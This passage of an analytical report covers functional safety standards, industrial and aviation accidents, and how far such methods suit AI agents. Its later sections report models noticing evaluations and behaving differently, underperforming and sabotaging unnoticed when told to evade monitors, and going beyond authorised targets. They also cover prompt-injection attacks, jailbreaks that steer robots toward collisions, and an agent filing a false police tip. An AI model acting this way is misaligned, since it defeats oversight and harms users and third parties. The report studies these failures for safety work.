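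Some engineers think the pessimism about measuring software reliability has gone too far. Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case. He accepts that this won't always be practical, so standards are unlikely to require it. A company that only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk.

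IEC 61508 is inconsistent about demonstrating software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for SIL 4 software, where the method is least practical, while another part of the standard describes how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability. The paper also quotes the drafters of a different standard, who gave no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

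For software, an assessor certifies the process and not the failure rate. A SIL 3 certificate shows that the developers worked in the way the committee recommended for SIL 3, not that anyone has observed less than one failure in ten million hours. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the industry relied on procedures because no method of measuring software failure had won wide acceptance. We can only learn whether those procedures prevent accidents by studying accidents.

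### What the accident records show

HSE examined 34 incidents involving control systems and identified the main cause of each by the stage at which the mistake occurred.

| Stage of the main mistake | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after the system went into use | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

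In the largest group of failures, the system did what the engineers had specified, but the specification was wrong or incomplete. Bad programming and worn-out parts were not the cause. This supports the method in IEC 61508, which requires engineers to analyse hazards before they design anything.

But the review can't show whether the standard worked, because HSE first published the analysis in 1995, three years before IEC 61508 appeared. The review covers only failures, so it has no comparison with systems that ran safely. It also has only 34 cases, which HSE chose to teach lessons. HSE reprinted the analysis unchanged in the second edition of *Out of control* (2003) and described the findings as still valid.

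In *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002) describe HSE's plan for a successor with many more incidents, sorted by the stages in IEC 61508. They planned to gather anonymous data from several companies and expected some to resist reporting. Without those data, nobody could compare failures before and after a company adopted the standard.

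The committee did not fully act on the main finding either. *Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods*, a 2015 conference paper, reports that the 2010 edition doesn't require anyone to check whether the safety requirements are consistent or complete. In the blade example, nobody would have to check whether the cover can stay shut while a worker reaches the blade from below. The IEC (2024) published a supplement on using mathematical and logical methods to establish exact properties of software in August 2024, 29 years after HSE's review.

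National accident figures don't show whether functional safety standards made machines safer. Far fewer people die at work in Britain than in the 1970s, but deaths had already fallen by more than half before IEC 61508 came out in 1998. Factories closed, new laws took effect and machines got better guards over the same period. Companies that adopted the standard early were probably careful already.

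#### Injuries at certified workplaces

Economists have tried to separate the effect of a standard from the effect of the kind of company that adopts it. The best evidence is about OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO replaced in 2018. It isn't a functional safety standard, but like the software part of IEC 61508, it prescribes procedures and sets no limit on the number of injuries.

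*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) linked confidential records from some of the world's largest certification companies to workplace injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and compared certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones. The certified workplaces were safer to begin with. After certification, their injuries also fell by about a fifth relative to the matched workplaces.

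Bureau Veritas, which sells such certificates, reports the first finding as proof that certified management systems attract safer organisations. But this also makes a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces misleading. If careful companies are more likely to apply, certified workplaces would have fewer injuries even if the standard did nothing.

Matching only partly deals with this. A new manager who cares about safety might both apply for the certificate and replace the old machines, and the records would show the certificate but not the manager. Employers also count their own injuries, most of which are ordinary cuts, strains and falls. A workplace can reduce all of these and still have a safety valve that won't close.

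An earlier study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), also found gains among 211 publicly listed American manufacturers. After certification, they did better than expected on safety, sales growth, productivity and profit. The gains were larger where operations were complex and closely linked, so that one fault could spread quickly. This is encouraging for high-risk industries. But certification may not have caused the gains, because profitable, well-run companies may get certified when things are going well.

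The results for OHSAS certification differ from those for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, whose members improved no faster than other companies. Unlike Responsible Care in its early years, OHSAS certification involved an outside auditor. The auditor is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, but two studies of different industries are not enough to prove it.

#### The record in the air

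Airliners provide the strongest case for software standards. In 2023, airlines made about 37 million flights and had one fatal accident, according to their trade association, IATA. Modern airliners depend on software to fly, yet investigators do not seem to have attributed any fatal airliner crash to software that failed to meet its specification.

Accident investigators have found software that followed a bad specification. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 on its way to Perth twice pitched downwards without any command from the pilots, and more than 100 people were hurt. A faulty unit had sent the flight computers brief false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The computers were designed to filter out such readings, but the filter failed if two of them came 1.2 seconds apart. Australian investigators found that this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight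 hours by that family of aircraft.

Testing probably would not have found the fault, because 28 million hours is about as long as the 3,400-year test. The flaw was in the filtering method the engineers had specified, so checking the code against the specification would not have revealed it either.

It is hard to say how much of aviation's safety record is due to DO-178C. Airliners also carry spare computers and sensors, pilots train for failures, regulators approve every design, and governments investigate accidents and publish the results. No manufacturer has built comparable airliners without the standard, so there is no comparison group.

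### When a safety function is only on paper

Easton lists five incidents that can be linked to poor management of functional safety, two of them in 2005. He says companies in the early years often left the standard to their control engineers, without help from mechanical or process specialists. Research he cites suggests the resulting safety functions were sometimes up to 50% stronger or weaker than necessary. Other companies assumed their ordinary quality management was enough.

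In 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London overflowed because its gauge had stuck. The tank had a separate high-level switch that should have stopped the filling. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the supplier had not made this clear and the installers left the padlock off. The petrol formed a vapour cloud that exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that burned for days.

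The depot therefore had the right safety function and the right kind of equipment, but the switch didn't work. IEC 61508 calls for a test after installation, and a proper one would have revealed the fault. The companies had misapplied a sound requirement without anyone noticing.

HSE later examined 100 serious incidents with machines, and Operations Engineer, a trade magazine, concluded from them that following IEC 61508 is not enough without a good safety culture. In one case, an engineer opened an interlocked gate and went into a machine, which restarted because the interlock had failed. The case closely resembles the IEC's blade example, except that nobody had checked the interlock often enough.

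### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people, and in both, a program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle. MCAS corrected for this by moving the horizontal tail, so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. The first version of MCAS acted only when the aircraft was at a steep angle and the g-force was high, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After that, a false reading from a single angle sensor could set off MCAS. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the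 software used only one on each flight.

The safety analysis depended on what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Under American rules for airliners, the worse the effect of a failure, the less often it may occur.

- A "major" failure makes the crew's work harder, and may occur at most about once in 10⁵ flight hours.
- A "hazardous" failure may seriously injure a few people, and may occur at most about once in 10⁷ hours.
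- A "catastrophic" failure may destroy the aircraft. It may occur at most about once in 10⁹ hours, and no single fault may cause it.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation as major in normal flight and hazardous only in a steep, tightening turn. If it had rated the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. The rating assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. A US House committee found that Boeing had reason to doubt this, because one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

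The analysts also treated the failure as a single event. In the real crashes, MCAS started again a few seconds after each correction, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The false sensor reading also set off other warnings in the cockpit, so the pilots had to deal with several problems at once.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve each design, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act for it. The practice is old, and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to do it all itself. But those employees still depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. According to American prosecutors, two of Boeing's senior pilots also deceived the FAA about how widely MCAS could operate, and the company paid $2.5 billion in 2021 to resolve the case.

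After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

The software standard worked as intended. DO-178 helps ensure that a program meets its specification, and MCAS did. The mistake was in the hazard rating, as in many of HSE's 34 incidents. Boeing misapplied that step, and the FAA didn't check it closely enough. The rules were also partly to blame, because official guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react quickly and correctly.

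Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. IEC 61508 calls for an independent assessor at its highest level, and such an assessor might have questioned the rating. But the IEC lets a company use a separately managed unit of its own as the assessor, which would have permitted something close to Boeing's arrangement.

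### Toyota's runaway cars

In August 2009, a Lexus on loan from a dealer sped out of control near San Diego, and four people died. The dealer had fitted the wrong floor mat, which trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles because of mats and sticking pedals. Many drivers whose cars had accelerated unexpectedly suspected the electronics instead.

The American road safety regulator asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could cause dangerous acceleration at high speed. They added that this did not prove there was none, because they could not test every combination of events.

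A jury in Oklahoma heard a different account in October 2013. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert hired by the plaintiffs, had studied the source code for many months. He testified that the failure of one task in the software could leave the throttle open and disable several of the protections meant to catch the problem. He also found recursion, which programmers are supposed to limit under IEC 61508. Another expert, Philip Koopman, criticised the code for having more than 10,000 global variables, which many parts of a program can change, when good practice is to have close to none.

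The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Toyota denied that its software was at fault. Barr's side had shown that the car could behave this way if someone deliberately stopped the task, but nobody could show that this had happened in Bookout's car, so the verdict did not settle whether a software fault ever caused a crash. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal case about misleading the public, but that case concerned floor mats and pedals, not software.

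The case is weak evidence against functional safety standards because ISO 26262, the standard for cars, came out in November 2011, six years after Toyota built Bookout's Camry. IEC 61508 existed, and the British motor industry's MISRA guidelines already advised against recursion, but neither was compulsory. Federal rules required the throttle to close when the driver released the pedal, but did not cover how carmakers developed the software that controlled it. Carmakers in the United States also certify their own vehicles, so no official examined the code before Toyota sold the car.

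ISO 26262 would have made several of these problems harder to overlook. Under the standard, engineers should rate unwanted acceleration as a hazard, separate a safety monitor from the software it watches, and have independent people assess the most dangerous functions. Many carmakers now write the standard into supplier contracts, but it is still voluntary in the United States. Easton reports that some countries have made functional safety standards compulsory, and he argues that governments should seriously consider doing the same for self-driving vehicles.

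## Do functional safety methods work for AI agents?

Functional safety methods work well for the fixed limits that engineers can put around an AI agent, and badly for the agent itself. Engineers developed the methods for equipment like the machine with a blade under a hinged cover, and they relied on five assumptions:

1. They can write a complete specification.
2. They know the environment.
3. Faults come from worn parts, or from mistakes that someone can trace in the design.
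4. Nobody is trying to defeat the system.
5. The product stays the same after certification.

An agent weakens every one of them.

### How an agent breaks the assumptions

The blade's safety function can be stated in one sentence. An agent gets much of its specification from its user after the developer has finished testing, in requests like "sort out my travel for next week". No developer can list every acceptable way to do that. Specification mistakes were the largest cause of the control system incidents that Britain's HSE reviewed, even though the engineers knew what those machines were for.

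The designer of a machine guard also knows roughly who will lift the cover and how often. An agent with a web browser can encounter anything online, such as the police tip form that Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in.

When an ordinary program misbehaves, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that a machine learning model's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns. Engineers can retrain a model that behaves badly, but they have no faulty line to correct and can't be sure they have removed the cause. Khlaaf concludes that the techniques recommended in IEC 61508 are not enough by themselves.

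Prompt injection breaks the fourth assumption, and better resistance only partly repairs it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in an automated test, up from 96.23% before. That is about one failure in 480 attempts, which would fall within SIL 2 for a guard that is rarely needed. But an attacker can keep trying. If the attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 88%.

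Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and Astra eight weeks later. Some agents change between releases too, as they build up memories. ISO/IEC (2024) warned in TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, that a model which keeps learning gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

### Agents that notice the test

Regulators have been fooled before by a product that could detect a test. In 2015 American officials revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and turn up their pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. AI developers don't seem to have programmed anything similar, but their models often detect tests anyway.

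OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It uses "oversight gaming" for the worse cases, in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested several of OpenAI's models in 2026. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a preliminary version of GPT-5.5. Astra then did so much more often than Sol. Apollo concluded, according to Transformer, that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic on the forum LessWrong adds that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half the runs of one rather contrived test.

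These percentages count only what a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. A low figure could therefore mean that a model notices fewer tests, or that it mentions fewer of the tests it notices.

This matters for the statistics behind SILs. Agents ought to be easier to test than aircraft, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. About 22,000 copies running non-stop for eight weeks would collect the 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure that the lowest end of SIL 3 calls for. But the calculation assumes that the failure rate λ is the same in testing as in use. Suppose an agent recognises a share *q* of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only the other tests provide any information, so the time required rises from 3/λ to

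3 / (λ(1 − *q*))

If the agent recognises half of its tests, the engineers need twice as many test hours, and if it recognises 99%, they need a hundred times as many. Nobody can properly measure the fraction of tests it recognises (*q*), since a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

OpenAI's own results still carry some weight. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the Hugging Face break-in, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task in which it might go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Test awareness is very unlikely to explain the whole drop, but outsiders cannot tell how much it explains. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Real tasks are probably harder to recognise as a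 test. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded its system card to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

After the Volkswagen scandal, European regulators began testing emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. The equivalent for agents is to monitor them at work, as OpenAI now does for all external use of Astra that involves tools. But when researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

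### What safety committees did about machine learning

IEC 61508 contains little guidance on AI. The 2010 edition's table of software techniques includes using AI to correct faults, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a recommendation against it from SIL 2 upwards. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) attributes this advice to "dynamic reconfiguration", in which a system rearranges itself while running.

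Engineers disagree about how much AI this advice covers. The chip maker Analog Devices, in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes it to advise against using AI at all above SIL 1. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that it covers only AI that reacts to a fault, and not AI that engineers build into the controller from the start as a feature. The narrower reading fits the wording better, but it doesn't help manufacturers much because the standard has no method for checking a controller with AI built in.

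Railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical jobs such as spotting obstacles on the track, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper says AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80% to 99%, which is far short of what SIL 4 requires.

Carmakers could not avoid machine learning so easily, because they needed cameras that recognise pedestrians. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No part had broken, and Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recounts that the car's sensors had detected her but the software kept reclassifying her in the last five seconds.

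ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers then reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones until they can argue that few remain. That argument is plausible for motorway driving, but nobody knows how many hazardous situations remain undiscovered for an agent on the open web.

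TR 5469 came out in January 2024. The AI committee SC 42 wrote it with experts from the group behind IEC 61508, as KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* explains. (KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work.) The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), has a scheme with two parts. One part grades how close the AI is to the safety function, from level A, where it belongs to the safety system, to level D, where engineers have separated it so well that it cannot affect safety. The other part sorts the technology into three classes:

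- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and check with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II covers AI that doesn't meet those standards, but for which engineers can identify other methods that would make it acceptable.
- Class III covers AI for which nobody knows adequate methods.

An agent built on a large language model would probably belong in class III. The third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same classes. Its draft scope covers class I software, and covers class II software only when the standard is used together with TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469. It excludes class III software, although engineers can still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. The committee added no AI requirements to the software part, which refers readers to outside guidance. The IEC still leaves precautions against attacks to security standards, as it did in the second edition.

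The other two documents come from work on self-driving cars. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car industry's methods to AI components, including their training data. UL 4600 is an American standard first drafted by Philip Koopman, an expert witness against Toyota in the Bookout trial. It requires the developer of an autonomous product to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a particular use. The standard lists many matters to address but sets no pass mark for the product. The developer has to keep the argument up to date as the product changes, so UL 4600 suits a frequently updated agent better than the other documents do.

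| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | Functional safety in general | Current since 2010 |
| IEC 61508, third edition | The same, with a scope statement on AI | Final vote closed on 13 November |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in cars without a fault | Published 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published January 2024, guidance only |
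| ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts | Requirements, guidance and examples to follow TR 5469 | In development |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in cars | Published December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 |

The 61508 Association, the users' association for IEC 61508, expects the standard's third edition early in 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part of TS 22440 in May 2024, and comments on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, so the series is unlikely to be finished before the new edition of IEC 61508, which relies on it.

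### A simple function around a complicated one

Most of these committees have settled on much the same architecture, in which a complex component that engineers can't verify does the work, and a simple one that they can verify sits between it and anything dangerous. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. In TR 5469, the simple component is a "supervision function" that keeps the system within safe limits. The scope of TS 22440 published by BSI, the British standards body, also includes conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI.

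Factories have for years used safety devices that stop a robot regardless of what its software is doing. A light barrier, for example, stops the robot when someone breaks the beam. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) note in *AI at work* that an earlier ISO and IEC report on trustworthy AI simply pointed to classic devices such as light barriers for safety-critical functions.

The method works only if the simple part stays switched on. Uber had disabled its Volvo's built-in automatic braking in favour of its own system, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

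These methods also depend on real separation between the AI and the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives a sandbox as an example of how to reach level D, where AI has no effect on the safety function. OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents before the Hugging Face break-in. Before accepting a sandbox as sufficient separation, a committee needs to ask who has tried to break out of it.

### An agent that pays bills

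Consider an agent that reads a household's emails and pays its bills. The bank account's credentials stay with a separate payment service, and the agent can only send it requests. The service approves a payment of *x* euros if

*S* + *x* ≤ 500

where *S* is the total it has approved in the past 24 hours. Engineers still have to settle a few awkward details before this is a complete specification.

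- With a limit per calendar day, the agent could pay €500 just before midnight and another €500 just after it. A rolling 24 hours prevents this.
- If two requests for €400 arrive together, both might find *S* at zero and pass. The service has to handle them one at a time.
- A request for minus €400 would lower *S* and make room for more spending, so the service must reject negative amounts.
- A subscription costs €10 today and €10 every month after that. The service has to count the later charges or refuse subscriptions.

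The resulting program may be a few dozen lines long. Engineers can use a proof tool to show that no sequence of requests takes the total above €500 in any 24 hours. The proof doesn't depend on why the agent made a request, so it still holds if a malicious email has hijacked the agent, the agent treats its situation as a test, or the developer replaces the model next month. All five assumptions hold again because they now concern the payment service, not the agent.

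The proof covers only the service. The agent can get around the cap if it can also reach a browser with a saved credit card or edit the line that sets the €500 limit. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false police tip. If a hijacking went unnoticed for 60 days, the agent could spend €30,000 without exceeding its daily limit. The household therefore also needs a monthly cap or someone to check the statements.

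Unlike the cap, a requirement that the agent "acts in the user's interest" gives a test no correct answer to compare a purchase with, and gives a proof tool no formula to prove. For example, a user might ask for a printer when one model costs €140 and uses expensive ink, and another costs €180 and is cheaper to run. The right choice depends on how much the user prints, whether they have €180 this week and whether they would have wanted to be asked.

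A developer could have a second AI model check each purchase. The second model may catch many bad purchases, but it is also unverified, and text that fooled the first model may fool it too. The program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment also tended to fail on the same inputs.

Engineers can replace the vague requirement with narrower ones that they can build into the payment service, such as a list of approved payees or a rule that a person confirms any payment above €50. An agent that meets all of these requirements can still buy the wrong printer.

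### Where limits run out

A cap on each agent does not limit what many agents do together. If one fraudulent invoice fools 10,000 households' agents and each pays €500, the thief collects €5 million without any agent exceeding its cap. The bank could also limit how much a new payee receives in a day, but only if someone has anticipated this hazard. The Hugging Face break-in also began with permitted actions.

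Limiting quantities can't prevent some harms. A cap of one form a day would not have stopped the false police tip, which was a single form. An agent may also have good reason to read a salary file and to send emails, but cause damage by doing one after the other. Engineers can block particular combinations, for example by denying internet access to any agent that has opened a confidential file, but this also prevents useful work.

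The tip also falls outside functional safety's definition of harm, which ISO/IEC gives as injury or damage to health, property, or the environment. Wasted police time and leaked secrets don't obviously count.

Functional safety engineers usually want a system to have a safe state, a condition it can switch to when something goes wrong. A machine with a blade, for example, can stop the blade. For a household's AI agent, refusing a payment is fairly safe unless a bill such as rent is due. For an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server, stopping might be the most dangerous option.

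### When the agent has a body

Older safety standards still help with robots that take instructions from AI models, often called embodied AI. For example, a technical specification for robots that work beside people limits how hard a robot may press on someone's hand to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg. ISO brought the specification's content into its main industrial robot standard in 2025. A controller can enforce this limit whatever instructions the model sends.

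In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) give an example that a limit on force would miss. A humanoid robot might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table, without exceeding any force limit, because it doesn't understand that the glass will slide off and break. They also report that researchers have used jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, to make robots plan deliberate collisions with people. A force limit would help there if the robot had to obey it. They consider existing rules for robots a poor fit for machines that learn continuously and act with a lot of autonomy, because these traits undermine the usual safety testing.

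Even stopping is harder for a two-legged robot than for a robot arm. Cutting the power makes the arm safe, but the two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto somebody. ISO has started separate work on robots that need active control to stay upright.

### Does the comparison help or mislead?

Hardly anyone proposes giving an AI agent a SIL, so the disagreement is about what is left of functional safety without one.

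Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, think the most useful part of functional safety, the safety case, still applies. They argue that the usual procedure, in which engineers determine a SIL and then choose the measures listed for it, can hardly work for machine learning. Instead, they would have the developer argue in an assurance case, another name for a safety case, that the chosen measures are sufficient for that particular system. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measurements that could supply some of the evidence, such as how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether a person can interrupt it. For the household's agent, the developer might claim that it can't lose more than €2,000 before somebody notices.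 The evidence might be the proof of the cap, an audit of other routes to the money, and a record of how quickly the bank detects fraud.

A bad safety case can be worse than none, because people believe it. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case had missed serious hazards, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. A developer whose agent has passed thousands of tests could easily make the same assumption, even though the agent may have recognised the tests and behaved differently because of it.

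Ladkin argues instead that TR 5469 treats AI as a model that answers queries from ordinary software, typically with a prediction. This doesn't fit a controller that sends commands straight to an aircraft's engines, as some experimental NASA systems did. His paper doesn't cover language models, but an agent that sends emails and runs programs resembles his controller more than a source of predictions, so the report's description fits agents poorly too.

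I find the case for transferring limits convincing, because a spending cap works for the same reason as a light barrier.

The argument for applying safety cases to agents is weaker, because a safety case depends on a reader who knows enough to find the gaps and has the power to reject it. Treating TR 5469 as a guide to agents would be a harmful mistake. Ladkin notes that courts tend to take IEC documents as evidence of good professional practice even when they contain only guidance, so a company could defend an agent in court by citing a report that was not written for agents.

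## Which requirements for AI agents can a committee write now?

A committee can write a requirement now if two laboratories testing the same agent would reach the same answer. Several controls in the software around the model meet this condition, as does the duty to report incidents. Laboratories can also measure resistance to prompt injection, but the results go out of date within months. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how often an agent acts against its instructions.

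| Requirement | What a tester can do | What makes the result out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Present forged, expired and copied credentials | A change to the identity system |
| Access limits | Try files, accounts and websites outside the task | A new tool or permission |
| Logging | Compare the agent's log with its tools' own records | A change to the logging software |
| Stop function | Time how long the agent keeps working | A new tool or type of sub-agent |
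| Incident reporting | Stage an incident and time the report | New staff or procedures |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Run attacks and count the successes | Better attacks |
| Staying within instructions | No agreed method | Unknown |

### Controls a laboratory can check today

Official advice already covers most of the first five rows. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many of their recommendations adapt ordinary computer security measures, which laboratories have tested for decades.

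**Identity.** The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of agents, and refusing any agent or key that isn't in it. A tester can present a forged key and see whether the system refuses it. A harder test is to copy a genuine key to another computer and try to use it there, but some products should pass. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. Han Xia, who helps to run an expert committee at China's industry ministry, said in July that the industry had not yet settled on common identification protocols, according to Yicai. A committee can avoid choosing a protocol by requiring only that the check works.

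**Access limits.** The agencies give the example of a company that checks its purchasing agent's permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to approve payments. The audit logs look normal because the payments came from the agent. A tester could withdraw a permission halfway through a task and see whether the agent's next attempt to use it fails. If the attempt succeeds, the system is relying on an earlier permission check.

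Some regulators can already ask about these controls. *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's bank supervisor OSFI, suggests unique identities, short-lived credentials, lists of permitted tools and regular access reviews. It links them to a technology risk guideline that already applies to banks, so there is no need to wait for a new standard.

**Logging.** In another of the agencies' examples, a company lets a maintenance agent write to any file on its devices. A dishonest employee asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. A tester can check this by making the same request as the employee, and can also compare what the agent reported with what its tools recorded. That comparison would have exposed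 the faked tool results in the Hugging Face break-in.

**Stop function.** Stopping an agent's program may leave its passwords working and its sub-agents running. In a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, Stephen T proposes a time limit between the decision to stop an agent and its full deactivation. The proposal would require the stop to cancel all credentials and open sessions of the agent and any agents it has delegated work to, and the company would have to rehearse it. A laboratory could test this by starting an agent, letting it create five sub-agents, pressing the stop button and timing how long it takes until every credential fails. The committee would still have to set the time limit and say what happens to half-finished work.

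**Incident reporting.** NIST, the NSA and CISA defined a control incident in October, and the California law on safety frameworks already gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, and Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false police tip. A better requirement would also cover detection. An auditor could have an agent do something harmless but unauthorised, without warning the monitoring team, and measure how long the team takes to notice.

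Like the household agent's spending cap, these controls still work if the developer replaces the model, but they don't test the agent's judgement.

### A score that goes out of date

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which people used prompt injection to attack 22 advanced AI agents in 44 realistic situations. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them made an agent break its rules, for example by giving out private data. When the organisers reused the best attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more resistant.

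The competition shows that a committee could specify a count of successful attacks. But a fixed limit would not last, because attackers share what works and many of the attacks transferred from one model to another. NIST had already run into the same problem in its hijacking tests.

The six agencies add that evaluation results can change with small differences in wording, vary from one situation to another, and only partly reflect real use. A laboratory that slightly rephrased its attacks might therefore get a different score for the same agent.

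A committee can still write a useful clause if it standardises the test method without listing specific attacks. It could require a laboratory to use attacks collected in the past 90 days, allow 100 attempts at each task, and put an expiry date on the certificate. Antivirus laboratories already work roughly like this. AV-TEST in Germany runs products against recently collected malware and publishes new results every couple of months, so a good score from two years ago is of little use.

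### No agreed measure of disobedience

Testing whether an agent stays within its instructions is much harder, because the tester first has to decide what the instructions meant. The six agencies describe an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. The agent did what it was told, so a tester can only call this a failure by assuming that the owner also wanted a secure server, and two testers may not make the same assumptions.

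Han and colleagues avoid some of this with their test for "excessive agency", which checks for explicit permission. This test is the closest to a candidate measure, but no standards body has adopted it, and the draft expires on 6 January 2027. The test also needs a list of the actions that require permission, so it tests only for known bad actions, and nobody had listed submitting a form to the police.

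Companies have their own tests, such as OpenAI's for whether an agent goes beyond an authorised target, but nobody can yet say how a rival's agent would compare. Some agents also behave better when they recognise a test. The six agencies mention this problem and conclude that current methods are so weak that reliably validating agents' security is "nearly impossible". They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

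A committee that set a limit now would not know what the number measured. It would be more sensible to require developers to publish their test methods, the results and every uninstructed action they know of. A later committee could use that information to set a limit.

### Rewriting one requirement

Almost everyone who gives advice on agents recommends that a person approve the most dangerous actions. The wording varies a lot.

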